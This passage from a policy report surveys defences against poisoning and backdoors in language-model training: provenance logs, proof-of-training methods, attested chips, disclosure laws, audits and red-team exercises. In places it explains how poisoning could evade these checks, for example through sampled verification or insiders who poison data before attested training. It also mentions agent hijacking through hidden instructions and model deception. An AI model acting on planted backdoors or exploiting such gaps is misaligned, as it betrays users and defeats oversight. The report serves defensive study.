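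Protection is weaker between checkpoints because the weights change at every update, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the weights, the data and other details at every update, but admit that this would create serious storage problems. The weights alone of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving them after each of 100,000 updates would take up about 200 petabytes.

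Provision 8.1.2 of the UK government's code requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they share. A company that downloads a checkpoint can then confirm that it has the file the developer released. If the company checks the hash, it can detect a poisoned copy from an imitation website. The hash gives no protection when the attacker published the original model.

An AI bill of materials connects these records, ideally by giving a hash for each dataset version and earlier model used to build a system. If a dataset turns out to be bad, its owner can find every affected product in seconds. Software companies already use such lists, but the UK government's guide to implementing the code says ordinary ones list software libraries but not models or datasets. It describes AI versions as an emerging field and tells developers to rely on file hashes and their own version-tracking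 tools for now.

These measures slow people down, because engineers who could once fix a dataset in a minute must wait for a colleague's approval. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams, so that no single insider understands them all, but they concede that this could produce worse filters. They think these drawbacks discourage companies, and that developing cheaper, less intrusive tools is a research problem in its own right.

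### Tracing a poisoned page

For public training data, provision 8.2 of the UK government's code recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose that on 1 September a security researcher reports a poisoned programming tutorial. An attacker had taken over the author's account and altered the page between 10 and 24 March. The author has since restored the page.

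The developer searches its log for the page's address and finds that its crawler collected the tutorial on 2 March and again on 18 March. The first copy predates the attack, but the second falls inside the dangerous period. An engineer retrieves the second copy from write-once storage, confirms that it still matches the hash recorded the day it arrived, and finds the attacker's text in it.

The developer now knows that it collected the poisoned page, but a filter might have removed it. The log of transformations shows that the page passed every filter and entered version 14 of the company's code dataset. According to the bills of materials, models A and B were trained on version 14. Model A also wrote practice exercises for a third model, C. The developer therefore needs to investigate only these three models.

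Training records also show when each model read the tutorial, which helps the developer work out how much training to repeat. Model A reached it at update 61,000 out of 90,000, and the developer has a signed checkpoint from update 60,000. If tests suggest that the poison changed the model's behaviour, the developer can go back to that checkpoint, remove the tutorial and repeat the last third of the training. Model B read the tutorial in its first few hundred updates, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of its training.

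Without the log, the developer would have much less evidence. In September, the page would show only the clean version. The developer could search its stored text for the attacker's words, but it might not have kept the raw text, and the researcher might not know the exact words. If it had recorded addresses without dates, it couldn't tell whether its crawler had visited before or during the attack. If it had no record of which datasets went into which models, it would have to suspect every model it had trained since March. Given the expense and uncertain evidence, many companies would probably do nothing.

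Tracing has limits even with perfect records. Other sites may have copied the tutorial, so the developer should search for similar text as well as the original address. Finding the page in a dataset doesn't prove that it affected the model. Tracing also began only after a stranger's report. If nobody had noticed the attack, the developer would have had no reason to look for the poisoned page, even though the log contained its address and date.

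### What a hash or signature proves

A matching hash or valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone hashed or signed it, but not that it was clean at the time. In the example, the poisoned copy of the tutorial would have passed every integrity check from 18 March onwards, because nobody altered it after it arrived.

An attacker can also get poisoned data signed by stealing the key or bribing an employee authorised to use it. The NSA guidance urges buyers to ask data and model suppliers for a formal certification, but the supplier certifies only that its product is free of *known* compromised data. An honest supplier could therefore certify a dataset full of undiscovered poison. The certificate is still worth having because it gives the supplier a reason to check and the buyer someone to hold responsible.

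Hashes also can't show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, a gap that matters more when the developer itself may be dishonest. A company could publish accurate hashes of a clean dataset and a model, even though it had trained the model on that dataset plus 250 poisoned documents. Researchers have proposed several ways to prove the connection between a model and its training data, but Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, judge that none is yet practical for an outsider checking a frontier model.

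### Re-running parts of the training

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to let developers prove that they owned a model. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. A verifier then chooses a few intervals and repeats the training in each, starting from the earlier checkpoint (*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, 2023). If the result is far from the developer's next checkpoint, the verifier rejects the proof.

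The developer has to provide the storage, and the verifier has to provide the computing power for any training it repeats. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so verifiers will normally check a sample. That is reasonable in an ownership dispute, because a thief would have to fake the model's entire training history, but a poisoner may need to falsify only a small part of it. If the developer cheated in one interval out of 1,000 and the verifier checked 50 at random, the verifier would have a 5% chance of checking the falsified one.

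Even then, the verifier might not notice. Two honest runs on different computers end with slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. A backdoor needs very little data, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that such checks could miss one. Jia and colleagues demonstrated the verification method on image-recognition networks that were tiny by current standards, and Zingg and colleagues consider it too fragile to provide a real guarantee.

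In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) shifted the question from who owned a model to what data it had learned from. They defined a "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They suggested that the developer commit in advance to its random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices in training, including the order of the data. This matters because an attacker who can choose that order can sometimes poison a model without adding anything to the data.

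Their other check relies on the fact that a model temporarily memorizes recent training examples unusually well. If a developer says that a batch of text came just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict that text better than it otherwise would. The check takes fairly little compute and fits the way developers already train large models. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

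The method is weakest against poisoning, because a model can have memorized all the data its developer declared and also have learned from undeclared data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the method with their own and found that it couldn't reliably detect such additions.

Liu and Sharma's system makes a signed record of every update as it happens. Each entry contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so nobody can later remove or insert an entry without breaking the chain. The system picks about 1% of updates at random and repeats them to confirm that the declared data produced the recorded change. An outsider can also use the record to check whether training included a particular piece of text, which would have helped customers worried about the poisoned tutorial.

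The cost is low. The largest test was on a model with about 2 billion parameters, where the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. But repeating 1% of updates gives good protection only if the cheating affects many of them. If $k$ updates used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{k}.$$

This comes to about 10% for 10 updates, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the levels of poisoning that other researchers have found effective, but they spread the undeclared data evenly through the run. Cheating confined to a few updates would be much harder to catch at the same checking rate. It might also work less well, because the rest of the training could weaken its effect on the model.

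The system has to run on the developer's own machines, so the developer could try to tamper with it. The fast version depends on a program written to be very hard to understand or alter, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a student who wants to exaggerate a result, but less so for a large company or a government, which would have skilled engineers and plenty of time to reverse-engineer the program.

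### Making two computers agree exactly

Verifiers have to tolerate discrepancies because of how computers round numbers. A machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition of 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and training involves an enormous number of such sums.

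*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results at intermediate stages and shares its rounding decisions so that an auditor can round the same way. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. An auditor can therefore demand a perfect match, but still has to repeat the training.

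Donaghy and colleagues extended exact checking to a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Their software performs sums in the same order and generates the same random numbers on every type of hardware, and it feeds the model its data in the same order however many machines are used. Anyone can repeat a single step of the training run on an ordinary computer and check whether the result matches bit for bit. Repeating the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so the researchers want many volunteers to certify a few steps each.

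This is the strongest check available at that size, because it leaves no margin of error for a dishonest developer to exploit. But it depends on volunteers checking the whole run. If they check 90% of the steps, a single falsified step has a 10% chance of escaping detection. The exact arithmetic also makes the core calculations several times slower, which few companies would accept for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Zingg and colleagues add that the method places heavy demands on whoever does the checking.

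The design includes publishing the data openly. If that data contains poison, every volunteer will reproduce the poisoned model perfectly, so a match does not show that the data is clean.

### Keeping the data secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, and letting auditors repeat the training would mean showing it to them. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic technique meant to avoid this by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a hash of its dataset and a hash of its model, then prove that a particular training program produced the model from the dataset, without showing the verifier the data or the weights. But the program itself would have to be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and companies often regard their training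 methods as trade secrets.

The mathematical proofs are convincing, but producing them for a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes a little under a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the model, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take up to 28 hours on the same hardware, and 100,000 updates would take about 300 years. More chips and better techniques would shorten this a great deal, but the reduction needed is very large.

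Developers can reduce the work of proving how a model was trained by proving only part of the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because a developer can leave the large original model unchanged and train only a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties a proof of fine-tuning to a list of approved data. The proof fails if someone uses an example from outside the list, skips an update or changes the settings, so an insider could no longer add a few poisoned examples unnoticed.

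Another way to reduce the work is to prove a fact about the trained model instead of proving every calculation. A developer might prove that its model reaches a certain score on inputs that an auditor chose, and the work this takes doesn't increase with the length of the training. But this is a much weaker defence against poisoning, because a backdoored model can score well on any input that lacks the trigger.

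### Trusting the chip

A developer can avoid most of this extra calculation if outsiders trust its hardware. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to change. Zingg and colleagues describe how training could use one. When the training program starts, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. A user can check the signatures and compare the hashes with the published program, data and model.

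The user no longer has to trust the developer but must trust the chip's manufacturer. The sealed area must also withstand an attacker who owns the machine and can, for instance, try to infer its secrets from timing or power use. Researchers have demonstrated the method only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because sealed areas used to exist only in general-purpose processors. Nvidia now builds similar protection into some chips used for large-scale training, so Zingg and colleagues think this limit may soon disappear. Of these methods, attested hardware seems most likely to be the first used on the largest models, because it adds little computation and nobody has to repeat the training.

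Attested training, in which the chip signs a report of the training run, would be most valuable against a chief executive, the person internal controls are worst at stopping. A chief executive can pressure the employees who approve a dataset, and can order a secret extra round of training after the approved one. With attested training, the weights released after that extra round would not match the signed report, and anyone able to compare them would discover the mismatch. But the executive could instead put the poisoned examples into the official dataset before training began. The chip would then sign an accurate report and every hash would match, so the deception would be discovered only if someone outside the company could read the data.

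## The case for publishing training data and documentation

Outsiders who can examine a model's training data may notice problems the developer missed. Companies choosing between models could avoid those trained on doubtful sources, and a developer that expects outsiders to inspect its data has more reason to keep it clean.

Researchers have already learned a great deal from large text collections that anyone can download. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, and found 118 million articles from state media websites. State media supplied 17.8% of all the Uyghur pages. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of that rise came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking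 web crawlers.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese text in another public collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched. When the team gave an open model extra training on as few as 6,400 such articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The team couldn't search the training data of commercial models because the companies don't disclose it.

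Governments mostly publish this material for human readers, so neither study found poisoning in the strict sense. Both teams also knew which publishers to look for, and there were millions of documents to find. A few hundred poisoned pages from an unknown source would be much harder to spot.

Publishing training data could also lead a developer to check it. In the earlier example with invented figures, a $2 million check didn't pay for itself when a compromise had a 50% chance of discovery. If publication raised that chance to 70%, the check would save the developer an expected $2.1 million, slightly more than it cost. The risk of discovery is a weaker deterrent to a developer who plants the poison itself because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, outsiders would struggle to prove that the poison hadn't come from someone else.

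These benefits depend on what the developer discloses and to whom. The developer can publish a short summary, give documentation to regulators and business customers, let a third party examine the data confidentially, or release the data, code and weights to everyone.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including free, open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a summary must contain. Developers who don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

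The developer ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It names any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind and describes the others in general terms. For pages it collected itself, it names its crawlers, gives the months they ran and lists the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. The developer also discloses whether it trained on its users' data and names any models on the market that generated training data for it.

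This is far too coarse to expose a small attack. A developer who used 10 trillion tokens of public datasets would have to name only the datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. That threshold is about 700,000 times the amount of text in the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The list of domains is more detailed, and an attacker's own website might appear on it if most other sites contributed very little, but it would be one unfamiliar name in a very long list. If the attacker had used a large code-sharing site instead, the list would show only that site's name, which readers would expect to find there.

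The summary becomes more useful once someone has found an attack by other means. For the tutorial that an attacker altered for two weeks in March, customers could see whether a developer's crawler was running that month and perhaps whether it collected pages from that domain, but not whether it fetched the altered page. The names of the models that generated training data are more helpful. If researchers discovered that one of those models was compromised, they could use the summaries to find some of the models trained on its output.

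California requires less detail. Since 1 January 2026, its law AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) has applied to generative AI systems available to the public, except some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve points, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers don't have to list web domains or name every dataset above a certain size, so poisoned documents would be even harder to find from these summaries than from European ones.

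An earlier version of the bill would have required sample values from the data and a description of any cleaning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that the disclosures could reveal important business information and strategies. The final law doesn't require samples, and developers need only disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A few samples would almost certainly have missed any poisoned data, but a proper description of the cleaning might have shown customers whether the developer had looked for it. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. The law has already led to litigation.

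Legislators wrote both laws mainly to address problems other than attacks on training data. The Commission's notice discusses copyright, privacy, discrimination, research and competition, while the California committee discussed bias, privacy, copyright and consumer confidence. These priorities affect which data developers must describe most fully. For data licensed from copyright holders, the European template requires little more than the type of media, because the copyright holders already know about the deal. Developers must name private datasets from other suppliers only if the public already knows about those datasets. A security inspector would want more detail about both kinds of data, because attackers can target suppliers.

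The template also has a section on removing illegal content but none on tampering. In a voluntary provision of the template, the Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they collected protected works from a particular domain. If developers answered similar questions from security researchers about exact pages and dates, the researcher who found the altered tutorial could learn which models had been exposed without developers having to publish their data.

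### Documentation for regulators and customers

Some information that developers won't publish can still go to officials and to companies that build on their models. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that shows who may see each item. Signatories must document the information it lists, keep it up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model should receive their items without justifying a request. The AI Office must ask for its items, state its legal basis and request only what it strictly needs.

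These companies learn what types of data the developer used, broadly where it came from and how the developer cleaned it. Officials can also obtain an account, with a recommended length of up to 400 words, of how the developer chose its data and how it detects unsuitable sources. The form's examples of unsuitable material are illegal content, abusive images and unlawfully processed personal data. The list is open-ended, so a developer could describe its checks for poisoning in this account or leave them out.

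Officials could not use the form to find 250 poisoned documents, because it describes the training data but doesn't include any of it. Even the form's most exact figure, the amount of training data, is too imprecise to help. The AI Office receives this amount to at least two significant figures, so a developer who reports 15 trillion tokens could have used almost 500 billion more or fewer.

The form has a field for a hash of the model, where one is available, but the hash is intended only for officials. That makes little sense for security, because the companies that install the model need to confirm that they have the right file. Models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from the form unless they pose systemic risk, so a company that downloads a free checkpoint may get no form.

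A customer may learn more by asking its own questions. Signatories must give a company the extra information it needs to meet its duties under the AI Act, normally within 14 days, though they can still protect trade secrets. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a recruitment tool could cite its duty to protect against poisoning and ask what checks the developer had made, and it would have good reason to choose another model if the answer was vague.

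### Confidential access to the data

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose that the largest developers disclose their pre-training and post-training datasets to an outside body, which they describe in one place as a third-party evaluator and in another as a government auditor. Companies would submit their reports through a secure platform. The main aim is to stop models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, but another is to protect against poisoned data.

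Whether the auditor could find poison depends on what the companies hand over. Hausenloy and colleagues write of disclosing the datasets themselves, but the details they list for the reports are sizes, sources, composition and filtering methods. Those details alone would leave the auditor little better off than an official with the European form. The auditor would need the full text even to search for known poisoned pages, suspicious phrases and unusual clusters.

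OLMo 2, an openly released language model, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents. One person reading a document every second without a break would need about 100 years to read them all, so an auditor would have to rely on software. That would require the technical expertise that Hausenloy and colleagues say governments still have to build.

The proposal has a clear advantage over a developer's own checks because it also covers companies that sell data. An auditor that found poisoned text in one vendor's data could search for the same text in the datasets of every developer it oversees, whereas rival developers are unlikely to share their data for this purpose. The auditor would still have to confirm that developers had handed over the data they actually used, and signed training records or attested hardware could help. It would also have to guard its collection, since a database containing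 the training data of several leading companies would be very attractive to thieves.

### What full release makes possible

A few developers publish almost everything. They include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, and the Swiss group behind Apertus. Some others publish lists of web addresses instead of the text. This is weaker because a page may have changed since the developer collected it.

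Researchers who have the full training text can build tools to search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a model's answer with all of its training data, from pre-training to post-training. The system first indexes every position in the training text, sorting the positions by the words that follow them. It can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without scanning all 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the data and keeps the longest and rarest. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

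If a coding model trained on open data keeps inserting the same flawed line into people's software, a user could trace the line in seconds and might discover that it came from a group of nearly identical tutorials. Tracing would work less well for the backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, because random text rarely repeats anything exactly. But a researcher who suspected a particular trigger could search the index for every document that contains it, which isn't possible with only a summary or form.

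OLMoTrace matches text literally, so small changes can defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Liu and colleagues also caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

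Other methods try to measure cause more directly by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied one to OLMo 2's preference training, a stage of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They found that the model complied with some dangerous requests when the user added a harmless instruction about the answer's format. The behaviour resembled a backdoor, although nobody had planted it. Removing the examples their method ranked highest reduced the behaviour by 63%, and reversing the labels on those examples reduced it by 78%.

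This kind of tracing works best with access to both the model's weights and its training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much individual harmful examples contributed to wider misbehaviour in several models. The scores were most useful for the model that had produced them and less useful for other models. An outsider who has a company's dataset but not its model would therefore get weaker results.

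Tracing a behaviour to the training data behind it fails for many ordinary behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to stop OLMo from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words, yet removing the 10% that the tracing methods selected made no difference. The same methods worked when the researchers mixed a distinct set of harmful examples into harmless data. Poisoned examples are probably closer to this case, since an attacker adds them to teach one specific behaviour.

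Most tracing starts after someone has noticed bad behaviour, which is a serious weakness when the behaviour has a secret trigger. Ai2 (2026) describes how the research company Goodfire used the published data and checkpoints of OLMo 3 to predict, before a full training run, what preference training would change. Besides a known increase in compliance with harmful requests, the method revealed that the model would become more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which nobody would have thought to test for. A method that can find such an odd preference might also find one planted by an attacker, though in this case nobody had tried to hide it.

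## The case for independent and government testing

Most leading developers will probably never publish enough for the public to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, but they could let a few qualified outsiders examine it in private. Supporters of independent testing want outsiders to inspect the finished model and to test the training process by trying to corrupt it. They argue that a developer's assurances cover only what the developer knows, and that a dishonest executive may have approved them.

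Companies also have reasons to stop looking early. Finding a backdoor could mean repeating months of training, and the testers usually work for the people who want to release the model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the AI companies studied reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Backdoors get much less attention than those risks, so companies are unlikely to test for them more thoroughly.

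How much outside testers can find depends on their access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators must study a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Banerjee and Aarne think a tester who can only send queries is unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. They would combine inspection of the weights with audits of the training data, and run automated tests at every stage of training. Zhang's experiments support including the last stage, reinforcement learning, because backdoors grew stronger during it.

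### External evaluators under the European code

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice normally requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before putting it on the market.

Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators should receive. Where appropriate, they get the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing an input), raw outputs and written reasoning. They also get the version with the fewest safety measures, which may show behaviour that refusals would hide. The developer should provide relevant training data, past test results, computing power and help from engineers. Under the chapter, a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

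Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, good information security and, if they see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs or the model's answers without permission. This restriction is especially useful against backdoors, because an insider who could read the tests would learn what the evaluators were looking for and could train the next version to pass.

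As written, these terms are better than what evaluators usually get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. It adds that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, so a developer could provide only raw outputs and argue that evaluators don't need the activations. The developer also chooses the evaluator, who may be lenient in the hope of being chosen again.

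A bigger weakness is that evaluators test for the systemic risks the developer has identified. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Data poisoning isn't one of them. An evaluator who studies manipulation might still find a planted political bias. A company could also add other risks, and the chapter's examples include concentration of power, which would fit a secret loyalty. Measure 3.1 mentions looking for data poisoning, but only as an example of how a developer might gather background information. An evaluator could therefore have the relevant training data for a month without being asked to search it for poison.

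A signatory can go without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few people specialise in finding backdoors in very large models, so even a company that wanted an outside test for backdoors might well rely on this exception.

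The exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model is harder to defend. A company can skip outside evaluation if it compares the new model with an accepted older one and foresees no materially different risk scenario. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A poisoned update could meet all these conditions, because the company wouldn't know about the poison. Poisoning may even help the update qualify by lowering its scores, as it lowered those of *Kerkoporta*'s coding agents on real software bugs.

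The Commission can request access to models and recall them under enforcement powers it gained in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators that developers choose. The public may hear little about the results of any of this testing. CSET points out that signatories have to publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only under limited conditions.

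### Attacking the training process on purpose

Testing a finished model doesn't show whether its developer would notice an attack on the training data. Someone has to attempt such an attack to find that out.

Banerjee and Aarne's model for this is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise that the US Department of Defense ran in 1997. An NSA team simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The defences proved inadequate even against these tools, and the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

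Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund similar exercises at leading AI companies. They would divide the work, because few people can both break into networks with the skill of a foreign intelligence service and corrupt a model. Teams from US intelligence agencies would try to get into a developer's data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms, such as Gray Swan AI or Trail of Bits, would assume that an attacker already had some access and try to sabotage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

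The private firms would work on a replica of the training process on isolated machines, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. In the early rounds, the attackers would have full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences. The organisers would then remove these advantages step by step to find out how much protection a developer needs before its staff can detect and block the attacks.

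As with the planted samples that test a filter, everyone can count what the defenders missed. A handful of attempts still proves little. If a developer misses a fraction $m$ of such attacks, its chance of catching all ten in an exercise is

$$(1 - m)^{10}.$$

A developer that misses one attack in five would have an 11% chance of a perfect score.

Dividing the work also means that nobody tests the whole attack. Suppose the intelligence team proves that it can reach the fine-tuning data, and a private firm proves on the replica that 300 altered examples would plant a backdoor. Nobody would yet have shown that an intruder could alter 300 examples in the real dataset without setting off an alarm. Joint exercises could test this once both kinds of team have had some practice.

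Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know whether a replica is realistic enough, or how to test attacks on pre-training data, whose effects might disappear in later training. Other research makes both problems look more manageable. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training survived post-training on entirely clean data. Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference, which suggests that a small, cheap replica might reveal a good deal about a larger model. However, they didn't test models as large as the leading ones.

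The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for leading developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. This requirement is surprisingly firm, since the proposal otherwise relies on voluntary standards. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share only anonymised lessons among the companies. This keeps attack methods from adversaries, but a bank choosing between two developers wouldn't learn which one had failed.

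### What government testers look for

The main American testing body, a centre within NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has since adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its new name and lists duties that include evaluating adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". CAISSI's evaluations under its voluntary agreements with developers concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

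CAISI's duties explicitly include looking for backdoors in Chinese models, but don't mention looking for them in American ones. This division makes sense if the main fear is that a foreign government will order its companies to plant backdoors, but it makes much less sense for poisoned web pages, which American developers also collect.

CAISI has the access it would need to look for backdoors. A March presentation by NIST (2026) describes agreements that give the centre privileged access to leading developers' models before and after release. The developers also waive their terms of service so that its staff can probe for security problems. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs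 Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. The centre shares its results with developers in confidence, so users might never learn of a backdoor that it found and the developer removed.

The centre's published work on Chinese models is more relevant to planted bias. In a September 2025 evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This is good evidence of a slant, but not enough to identify its source. DeepSeek may have trained its models to satisfy Chinese regulators, or the models may have absorbed the slant from ordinary web text, as Waight and colleagues' experiments suggest could happen. The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to agent hijacking, which CAISI calls a key area of focus. In these attacks,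 the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads while working, and doesn't need to touch the training data. This summer the centre assessed another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

NIST also helps to test tools that might find backdoors. Its AI security work includes the TrojAI challenge rounds, which NIST (2026) describes as tests of "Trojan detectors" on data poisoning ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, set up the wider TrojAI programme.

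The British government's AI Security Institute has contributed most visibly through research. It worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on Souly and colleagues' study of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. It also tests leading models for other kinds of misbehaviour. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) mentions the AI Security Institute's warning this summer about unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks. Tests like these could expose a model with a secret loyalty, but the testers would struggle to tell whether an attacker had trained it to deceive people or it had learned to do so in normal training.

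### Access before release in the United States

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities".

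The order doesn't mention poisoning, backdoors or planted bias. Its tests are meant to establish how much damage a model could do to other people's computers, not whether someone has secretly changed the model. Officials with a month's access could also look for hidden behaviour, but the order doesn't require them to.

The framework might go further, but outsiders can't check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still hadn't released it. On 30 October, officials told the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents, that they would withhold all 60 pages they had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The officials refused even though the two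 sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the framework as a test of hacking capabilities, which matches the order, so it probably doesn't cover poisoning.

The White House's AI vetting plan also leaves out the models that attackers can corrupt most easily. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that it exempts open models. Testing the original version of an open model wouldn't protect people who install an altered one, but it would give them a trusted version to compare their copy with.

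The government could demand tests for poisoning if it wanted them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is now voluntary in name only.

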